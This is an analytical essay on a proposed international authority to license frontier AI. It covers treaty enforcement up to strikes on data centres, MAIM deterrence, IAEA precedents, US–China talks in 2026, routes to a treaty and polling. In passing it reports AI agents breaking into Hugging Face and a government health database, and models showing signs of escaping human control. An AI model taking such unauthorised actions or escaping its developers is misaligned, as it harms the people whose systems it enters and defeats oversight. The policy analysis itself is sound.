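1. A member raises a concern. The accused government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If this does not settle the matter, the council can gather evidence, order an inspection and decide whether there was a violation.
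3. It can require more monitoring or tighter limits on the country's AI work.
4. It can require the country to surrender AI hardware.
5. It can call for sanctions.
6. It can recommend "protective actions", which include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

The third and fourth steps depend on the offender's cooperation, while sanctions depend on other countries' cooperation. The authority would have unusual leverage in imposing sanctions because so few companies make advanced chips. Under both drafts, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the treaty. The book's version would also require the agency's permission to sell those countries any other chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, which includes the processors in most phones. These restrictions would hurt most countries badly. The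 United States would suffer much less because it designs many of these chips, and China is building its own supply chain.

Under Article XII, any member could take a protective action, without waiting for the council's recommendation, if it had "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and could not seek territory or a change of government. The attacker would publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The same rules would apply to actions against countries that had left the treaty or never joined it.

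The council would review each action only after it was taken. In the two-country version, its decisions would need consensus, so the United States could block a finding that its own air strike was unjustified.

The threshold for a strike is also lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because any unauthorised run above the limits counts as an attempt to build it. Renting the chips for a run of 10^24 FLOP costs roughly $2 million, so a company that spent that much on an illegal model could become a target. A strike on such a small project would probably fail the proportionality test, but the attacker would be the first to decide whether it did.

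Members are supposed to try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before using force, except in an emergency. A developer with 100,000 chips could break the overall limit in seven hours, long before its government had to acknowledge a complaint. Almost every case involving a large site could therefore count as an emergency.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* cites Yudkowsky's similar proposal in *TIME* in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Scher and colleagues argue that putting such threats in writing is better because it makes them more effective and allows the treaty to limit their misuse. They treat military action as a last resort, but think that without the option of force, the treaty would not deter a government that wrongly saw superintelligence as beneficial.

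### Would such strikes be legal?

The UN Charter forbids countries to use force against each other except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Article XII relies on the self-defence exception. Article 51 of the Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long argued over whether a country may strike first.

Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first in self-defence if an attack is about to happen. The usual test dates from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be instant and overwhelming, leaving no time to deliberate. Far fewer lawyers think a state may strike to prevent a danger that might develop later. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor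 in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack.

A forbidden training run is even harder to treat as grounds for self-defence, because the developer may not intend to attack anyone, and MIRI mainly fears an accident. Defenders of Article XII can answer that self-defence would be worthless if a country had to wait until a superintelligence was already acting against it. Opponents can reply that almost any government could use secret evidence to make this claim about a rival's laboratory, and that accepting such claims would seriously weaken the ban on force.

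A country that joined the treaty would at least have consented to Article XII. The African Union's founding treaty is a partial precedent, since it lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. But lawyers disagree about whether a government can consent in advance to an attack that it later opposes, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The legal case for an attack would be weakest against countries outside the treaty, because they would not have consented at all. The authority would also have the fewest other ways to act against those countries.

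Precedents do not settle how the authority's decisions would be enforced. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a case of countries acting to stop a dangerous technology, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls the same strikes illegal.

### The risk of war

Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries bombed their nuclear sites. The United States has thousands, and if China bombed the data centre in Virginia, a promise in Article XII would be unlikely to stop an American president from retaliating. Even a cyberattack might lead to a wider conflict if it damaged a power station or cut off electricity to hospitals. Many data centres are near cities, and Scher and colleagues chose not to require new ones to be built elsewhere, partly because they think other countries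 could disable them without much harm to bystanders.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI also makes it easier to misjudge a rival. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but estimates of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two countries might each expect to win a war. A government might also attack early because it feared that a rival would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. The paper describes a race without a treaty, so the alternative to enforcement is also dangerous. Good inspectors would reduce these misjudgements, but if the United States refused to admit them, China would have to decide whether to attack using the same poor estimates.

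### Deterrence without a treaty

Some strategists think governments could restrain each other's AI development without an authority. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a country whose rival is close to superintelligence. The country has reason to wreck the project before it succeeds, because the rival might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and become able to dominate everyone else. The country could begin by spying, then corrupt the training data or quietly make chips fail. If that did not work, it could openly attack the cooling or power supply, and finally use missiles. Expecting this, the rival would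 not try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in roughly this position, and that this standoff could hold back superintelligence without long negotiations.

They also doubt that anyone could build a secure enough data centre. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and total spending might reach several hundred billion dollars. Even then, insiders and hackers could still damage it.

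The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But nuclear retaliation responds to an unmistakable explosion, while MAIM requires a government to decide in advance whether somebody else's training run has become too dangerous. The MIRI essay *Refining MAIM* argues that this line would be unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage might not stop progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that a rival's progress is hard to observe. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

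Better computer security usually improves safety by stopping thieves from copying models, but it could also make the threat of attack under MAIM more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence to a race but warn that if developers learned to keep out hackers and saboteurs, only missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

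Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that the right stabilising measures could turn the urge to sabotage into a system of deterrence. The measures in the original paper included data centres far from cities, an agreed order of escalation, inspections, and switches that would let countries jointly shut down AI projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI paper, agrees that stability requires each side to be able to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it, and notes that governments could improve both abilities.

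With all these measures in place, MAIM would look a lot like a treaty. Governments would still need to agree on which projects were unacceptable and let each other's inspectors in. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a moratorium as "toothless" without verification and the threat of force, but MIRI's drafts include both. The two sides disagree mainly about order. MIRI would settle the limits first and use force against violations, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to push governments towards transparency. Their approach could start without a signed agreement, but the limits might then be tested for the first time by an attack.

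### How enforcement has gone at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, has had three hard cases. Iraq was under IAEA safeguards throughout the 1980s. After an Israeli air strike destroyed one of its reactors in 1981, Iraq put more effort into a secret programme to enrich uranium. The inspectors mostly checked what Iraq declared and missed the programme. The IAEA learned its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors on the Security Council's terms. The inspectors then dismantled the programme.

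Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998 as a precedent for protective actions, but most inspections then stopped for nearly four years. The case does not show that bombing makes a government cooperate, though Iraq does show that an inspectorate can disarm a country that has already lost a war.

The IAEA did detect a problem in North Korea. Its samples suggested in 1992 that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared, and in early 1993 the agency used American intelligence to demand a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, but North Korea had enough artillery within range of Seoul to make a war devastating. A deal froze the plutonium programme for eight years. When it collapsed, North Korea expelled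 the inspectors and left the treaty. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after the first nuclear test, in October 2006. North Korea has since tested five more bombs and probably has about 50 warheads.

The IAEA had more success at first with Iran. Its board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, Russia and China went along, and the Council imposed sanctions that helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States left in 2018, and the UN sanctions returned in 2025 after talks to restore the deal failed.

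This time Russia and China are on Iran's side. After the air strikes of June 2025, Iran refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a year later the IAEA's board demanded access but did not refer the matter to the Security Council. The board referred it on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and because each has a veto in the Council, the Arms Control Association thinks action there is unlikely. Iran told the board that the bombing had made safe access impossible, but *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the head of the IAEA sees no technical obstacle. In the three months to November, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station.

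The air strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running. But they also caused the agency to lose track of the enriched uranium, which Iran has not accounted for. An attack on a data centre could go wrong in the same way. It would destroy the chips, but the developer might already have copied the model to another site, and the inspectors who could have looked for it would be gone.

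Speed is also a problem. The board took fifteen months to refer Iran after losing access to the bombed sites. That delay is tolerable if a country needs years to build a bomb, but such a slow response would be useless against a training run that takes days.

The wider record is better than these cases suggest. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and historians give the treaty some of the credit. If an AI violation is likely to cause serious but limited harm at worst, a system that deters most countries and slows down the rest would be well worth having. That could not satisfy MIRI, since Scher and colleagues compare a single unauthorised superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. The authority could cut off a country's supply of advanced chips, which almost no country can replace. The IAEA has no equivalent tool, because a country with its own uranium mines can carry on under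 sanctions. But a cut-off would take time to work, because the chips already in the country's data centres would run for years.

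## Which governments would accept it?

No government has offered to put its own AI developers under an international licensing body. The United States, home to most frontier developers, opposes one. China wants the United Nations to lead on AI governance but has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Most support for binding oversight comes from countries with few frontier developers.

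### The American objection

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, "totally" rejected international governance of AI at the Security Council in September 2025. He rejected it again at an AI summit in New Delhi the following February, arguing that bureaucracy and centralised control would stop AI from improving people's lives. The warning to the Council in September 2026 was slightly softer because it accepted dialogue, provided that it did not drift toward global governance. President Trump restated the objection on 19 November 2026 at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

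The administration also sees the American lead as protection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled the AI talks with China, said the next day that the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Almost any treaty limit on computation would also restrict the United States more than any other country, because American companies own most of the known AI computing capacity. The United States might also find it harder to cheat than China would, since journalists, courts, Congress and former employees could expose a secret American project, and a Chinese one would face much less of this risk. That is a good reason to refuse a treaty unless it has strong inspections, which would reveal more about China than the United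 States can learn now.

The argument from leadership depends on American companies keeping control of what they build, because a lead over China gives no protection against an American model that escapes its developer. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that companies sometimes fail to keep that control.

A more sympathetic president would still need Congress. The Senate must approve a treaty by two-thirds, or 67 votes if everyone is present. In 1999 it rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which President Clinton had signed. Neither party is likely to win 67 seats, so a treaty would probably need votes from both. A president could instead seek a simple majority in both houses, as President Nixon did in 1972 for a five-year freeze on missile launchers. A permanent authority with foreign inspectors would be much harder to pass this way, and a later president could withdraw from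 it more easily than Congress could agree to join.

### What China has offered

China's public position is almost the reverse. In September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China had always wanted the UN to be the main channel for building a fair system of AI governance. A reporter had asked him whether China was changing its approach, since it had long favoured broad cooperation, including ethical guidelines and procedures to keep AI under human control, but had just agreed to a narrow safety arrangement with the United States. Guo said China would pursue both kinds of cooperation (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制：愿同美方保持沟通交流* (2026)).

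China has also promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025 and the reporter at Guo's briefing described as recently founded. As China has presented it, the organisation would encourage joint research, common standards and wider access to AI, especially for poorer countries. It would not license training runs or inspect data centres. It could still make a licensing authority harder to create, because governments that had joined one world AI body might see little need for another.

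In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Because the journal's main readers are party officials, the essay makes it harder to dismiss Chinese talk of safety as diplomacy for foreign audiences. But it does not commit the government to anything, and many American officials would want China to admit inspectors before they believed such talk.

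China might gain from a limit on computation. If the limit stopped American companies where they are, Chinese companies could catch up and stay level with them, which would please Beijing and worry Washington. A complete halt would be less attractive to China. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, thinks that China's view of AI is shaped by the memory of having missed the industrial revolution, which led to a century of humiliation and unequal treaties, and that it has "absolutely no intention" of missing out again (Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Beijing would probably also ask the United States to lift its controls on chip exports in return for joining, although it has not published any such offer.

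China has accepted intrusive inspections before. Its chemical plants are open to OPCW inspectors, and it destroyed its old chemical weapons factories under the agency's supervision. But those inspections did not threaten an industry that its leaders consider vital to national power.

### The Security Council and the countries in between

France, which held the Security Council's presidency in September 2026, called a meeting on frontier AI for 23 September, chaired by its foreign minister. France argued that AI was a matter for the Council because AI makes dangerous expertise easier to get. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed the same day that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. This gave the meeting an example of harm to a country that had not helped develop the system.

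The meeting was a briefing, where the Council hears speakers but does not normally decide anything. Any of the five permanent members could also veto a proposal to create an authority there. The United States has objected, and Russia has expressed doubts about an AI counterpart to the IAEA.

Interest outside the Council has grown quickly. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in that autumn's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Many speakers worried about fair access as well as loss of control. An authority that restricted frontier AI would address only loss of control unless it also shared the benefits.

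More than twenty countries and the European Union signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, calling for binding international oversight of frontier models by governments instead of self-regulation by companies. This is the closest any group of governments has come to endorsing an authority. The signatories would still have to agree on what oversight means, and the declaration does not bind the countries where most frontier models are made. President Erdoğan of Turkey also asked for a common legal framework.

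Singapore signed the declaration too. In a speech to the Assembly on 26 September, Balakrishnan went further and suggested that governments "explore all options", including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions, leaving detailed obligations to later agreements called protocols. Balakrishnan wanted rigorous tests before developers deployed their systems and clear limits on what autonomous systems could do. A new institution might set common technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does for communications networks and the IAEA does for nuclear technology.

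Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. Singapore's idea is therefore closer to the regulator that Trager and colleagues designed than to either of MIRI's treaties. So far it has no draft text or date for negotiations.

Some candidates to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general have called for nuclear-style rules for AI. A secretary-general can draft proposals and bring governments together but cannot impose rules on them. The Security Council must also recommend a candidate before they can be appointed, so the United States, China and Russia can each veto a candidate whose plans they dislike.

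### What the United States and China agreed

The only formal arrangement on AI between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, came out of trade talks. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of those talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

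The U.S. and Chinese governments published slightly different descriptions of the arrangement. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text referred to AI and promised the exchange "in November" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the title does not limit the talks to superintelligence in the usual sense.

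Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. In mid-November the two governments still had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

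A Chinese official involved in the talks said the two sides had too little time in September and planned to discuss specifics in November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests what they might cover. The governments would first need a common scale of risks, including a definition of serious loss of control. They would then have to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do about a government that failed to report. The post also calls for more countries to take part. On the American side, Bessent expected the two governments to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

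A channel for governments to report AI incidents to each other would be useful even if it never led to a treaty. If an American model attacked a Chinese power company, a quick explanation from the American government might stop China from treating the attack as an act of war. But governments can report only the incidents they know about. OpenAI took days to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the American government could not have warned anyone promptly. The channel would work much better if national laws required companies to monitor their models and report incidents immediately.

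### Did the November round take place?

The dialogue was due to meet in November, but by early December neither government had announced that it had met. On 8 October a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, asked for the date, told reporters to ask the department in charge (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Caixin's column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after that meeting, still described the next round as scheduled for November. It suggested that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, a subject much closer to licensing than incident reports. Officials may have met privately or counted the summit as the round.

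Trump and Xi discussed AI during their hour together on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules. According to Bessent, the main result was an agreement that people should always be involved in major military decisions and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control. The new agreement covers how armies use AI but does not limit how capable a company may make it. It would also be hard to verify, since an inspector could not tell from outside whether an officer had made a decision or simply approved a computer's recommendation.

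Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm gestures between the leaders alongside an unresolved dispute over these controls. Analysts told CNA that the new curbs and an unfinished tariff deal could test the improvement in relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

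This falls far short of an authority, because the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to limit training, register chips, admit inspectors or require licences. The Cold War hotline gives some idea of how long those steps could take. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the partial test ban that August. They first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, and allowed inspectors into each other's missile bases only after a 1987 treaty. If AI followed the same timetable, inspectors would arrive in about 2050, long after most researchers expect the dangerous systems that advocates want to prevent. Inspections might come sooner, because AI inspectors could copy methods that arms controllers had to invent, but the Cold War shows that a hotline can coexist with an arms race for decades.

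### Three routes to a treaty

A deal between the United States and China, which others would later join, is the route that Scher and colleagues chose. Singapore's idea would start with a framework convention open to everyone. Guerreschi's 2024 essay would start with an assembly of smaller countries and leave the great powers until the end. Governments have tried all three approaches on other subjects:

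| Treaty | Who led the negotiations | Adopted | In force | Major powers that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | 1963 | 1963 | France and China |
| Climate framework convention | UN members | 1992 | 1994 | None at first; the United States announced its withdrawal in 2026 |
| Kyoto Protocol to that convention | Members of the convention | 1997 | 2005 | The United States |
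| International Criminal Court | Mostly small and middle-sized states | 1998 | 2002 | The United States, China and Russia |
| Ban on nuclear weapons | States without nuclear weapons | 2017 | 2021 | Every nuclear-armed state |

**A deal between two powers** is the fastest route once both want one. After years of failed talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the partial test ban in less than two weeks in July 1963, partly because they had stopped trying to agree on inspections. Inspections would be harder to leave out of an AI deal. Other countries might also resent a treaty that they had not helped to write and that left two countries in charge. India has always refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Americans and Soviets largely drafted, because it allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and denies them to everyone else.

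**A framework convention** is easier to join because it requires little at first, but governments that join may later reject binding limits. The US Senate approved the climate convention within months in 1992, since it set no binding cuts in emissions. In 1997, before negotiators had finished the Kyoto Protocol, senators voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries from cuts or would seriously harm the American economy, and no president ever sent them the protocol for approval. The ozone treaties did better, largely because a few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes. Frontier AI also comes from a few companies, but they would have no comparable substitute to sell if a protocol stopped them.

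Governments already have one framework convention on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it under President Biden. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but countries that join need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A UN convention with a similar exemption would leave out the military work that rival governments most want to check.

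**An assembly without the great powers** could start soonest, because it needs only willing governments. Guerreschi's comparison with the American convention of 1787 holds in one respect. The Articles of Confederation required all thirteen states to agree to any amendment, but the convention let the new constitution take effect once nine had ratified it. A treaty can likewise take effect among its members without every government's agreement.

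But the largest states took part from the beginning in 1787. Virginia, the most populous, had sent out the invitation to the earlier meeting at Annapolis. Pennsylvania and Massachusetts also came to the convention, and only Rhode Island, one of the two least populous states, sent nobody. The three large states had roughly two-fifths of the country's population, close to the share of world output that the United States and China produce today. Guerreschi's assembly would be like a convention without any of these three states, which could hardly have governed them even if it had written a good constitution.

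The thirteen states also had a common Congress, which endorsed the convention in advance, and had just fought a war on the same side. They could put pressure on a holdout. Rhode Island ratified in May 1790, by 34 votes to 32, after the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it. Fifty smaller countries could not put that kind of pressure on the United States. The constitution also did not settle whether a state could leave, and Americans fought a civil war over that question.

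The International Criminal Court is a better guide to what such an assembly might achieve. It has more than 120 members and has tried people for war crimes. But it cannot arrest anyone without a government's help, and the United States has imposed sanctions on several of its judges and prosecutors. An AI authority of the same kind could certify models within its members' borders but could not stop a training run anywhere else.

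A smaller group might have more leverage if it contained the right countries. The Netherlands makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes most of the memory used with those chips. If those two countries and Japan supplied only customers that accepted inspection, it would affect developers in both the United States and China. This is the strongest version of the route, but it is unlikely. South Korea and Japan depend on American military protection, and the Dutch machines contain American parts, which gives Washington some legal control over their export. All three countries would also give up a large part of their income.

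### Would voters support it?

Most polling on this subject comes from the United States, and the answers depend heavily on what the question leaves out. In 2025 Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. In the same survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Voters can want both the rules and the lead over other countries, but a treaty might make them choose between the two.

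The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, offered stronger options in a poll later that year. It found that 64% of American adults thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it, while 5% favoured fast development without regulation. In Britain, a YouGov poll in January 2025 for ControlAI, another campaign group, found that 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. A demand for proof of safety is hard to disagree with when the question does not mention that nobody can yet provide it, or what people would lose in the meantime.

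The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation came closer to asking about an authority. In 2024 it gave American voters arguments for and against several policies, then asked for their views. About three-quarters supported working towards an international agency that would regulate large AI projects. This is better evidence than answers to a single question from people who haven't heard the arguments. But a short exercise can't reproduce a real campaign, in which companies would advertise against the treaty and politicians would accuse each other of surrendering to China.

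Public opinion in China is harder to judge. Edelman, a public relations firm, found in 2025 that 72% of people surveyed there trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. But people who trust AI may still support rules for it, and the Chinese government does not depend on elections, so it could sign a treaty without public support.

### Would a disaster change minds in time?

Many advocates expect governments to act only after something terrible happens. Nuclear history partly supports this view. The hotline between Washington and Moscow and the partial test ban both followed the Cuban missile crisis. Only five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a treaty that requires countries to report nuclear accidents with effects across borders, and the Soviet Union signed it.

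But the same examples suggest that governments reach the easiest agreements first after a disaster. The Chernobyl treaty deals with notification, much as the US–China channel does. Governments didn't adopt a general treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and it has no inspectors and relies on members reviewing each other's reports. The destruction of two Japanese cities in 1945 led to the most ambitious plan, which failed.

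A disaster can also make governments trust each other less. Covid-19 killed at least seven million people, and governments spent years arguing about whether it had come from a Chinese market or a Chinese laboratory. They took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which they adopted in May 2025. It denies the World Health Organization any power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. The United States had quit the talks before the treaty was adopted, and has since left the organisation. An AI disaster might be just as hard to trace. If nobody could establish whether a model had escaped, a company had been careless or a government had attacked, governments might each build stronger AI to defend themselves.

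The events of 2026 are a small test of how governments respond to an AI incident. Within about two months of the Hugging Face break-in, the Security Council had met, more than twenty governments had called for binding oversight, and the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel. That was quick by diplomatic standards, but it did not change the American position on global governance. Nobody died in the break-in, and a worse incident would presumably have a greater effect. However, Miotti and others who want an early treaty fear that the first incident bad enough to change minds could also be one that people cannot recover from.

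Preparation may matter more than the size of the shock. The negotiators who wrote the Chernobyl treaty so quickly took much of its text from guidelines on reporting accidents that the IAEA had already published in 1985. Governments that would reject an AI authority today could still draft its rules on incidents and inspections, and test the equipment, without promising to use them.
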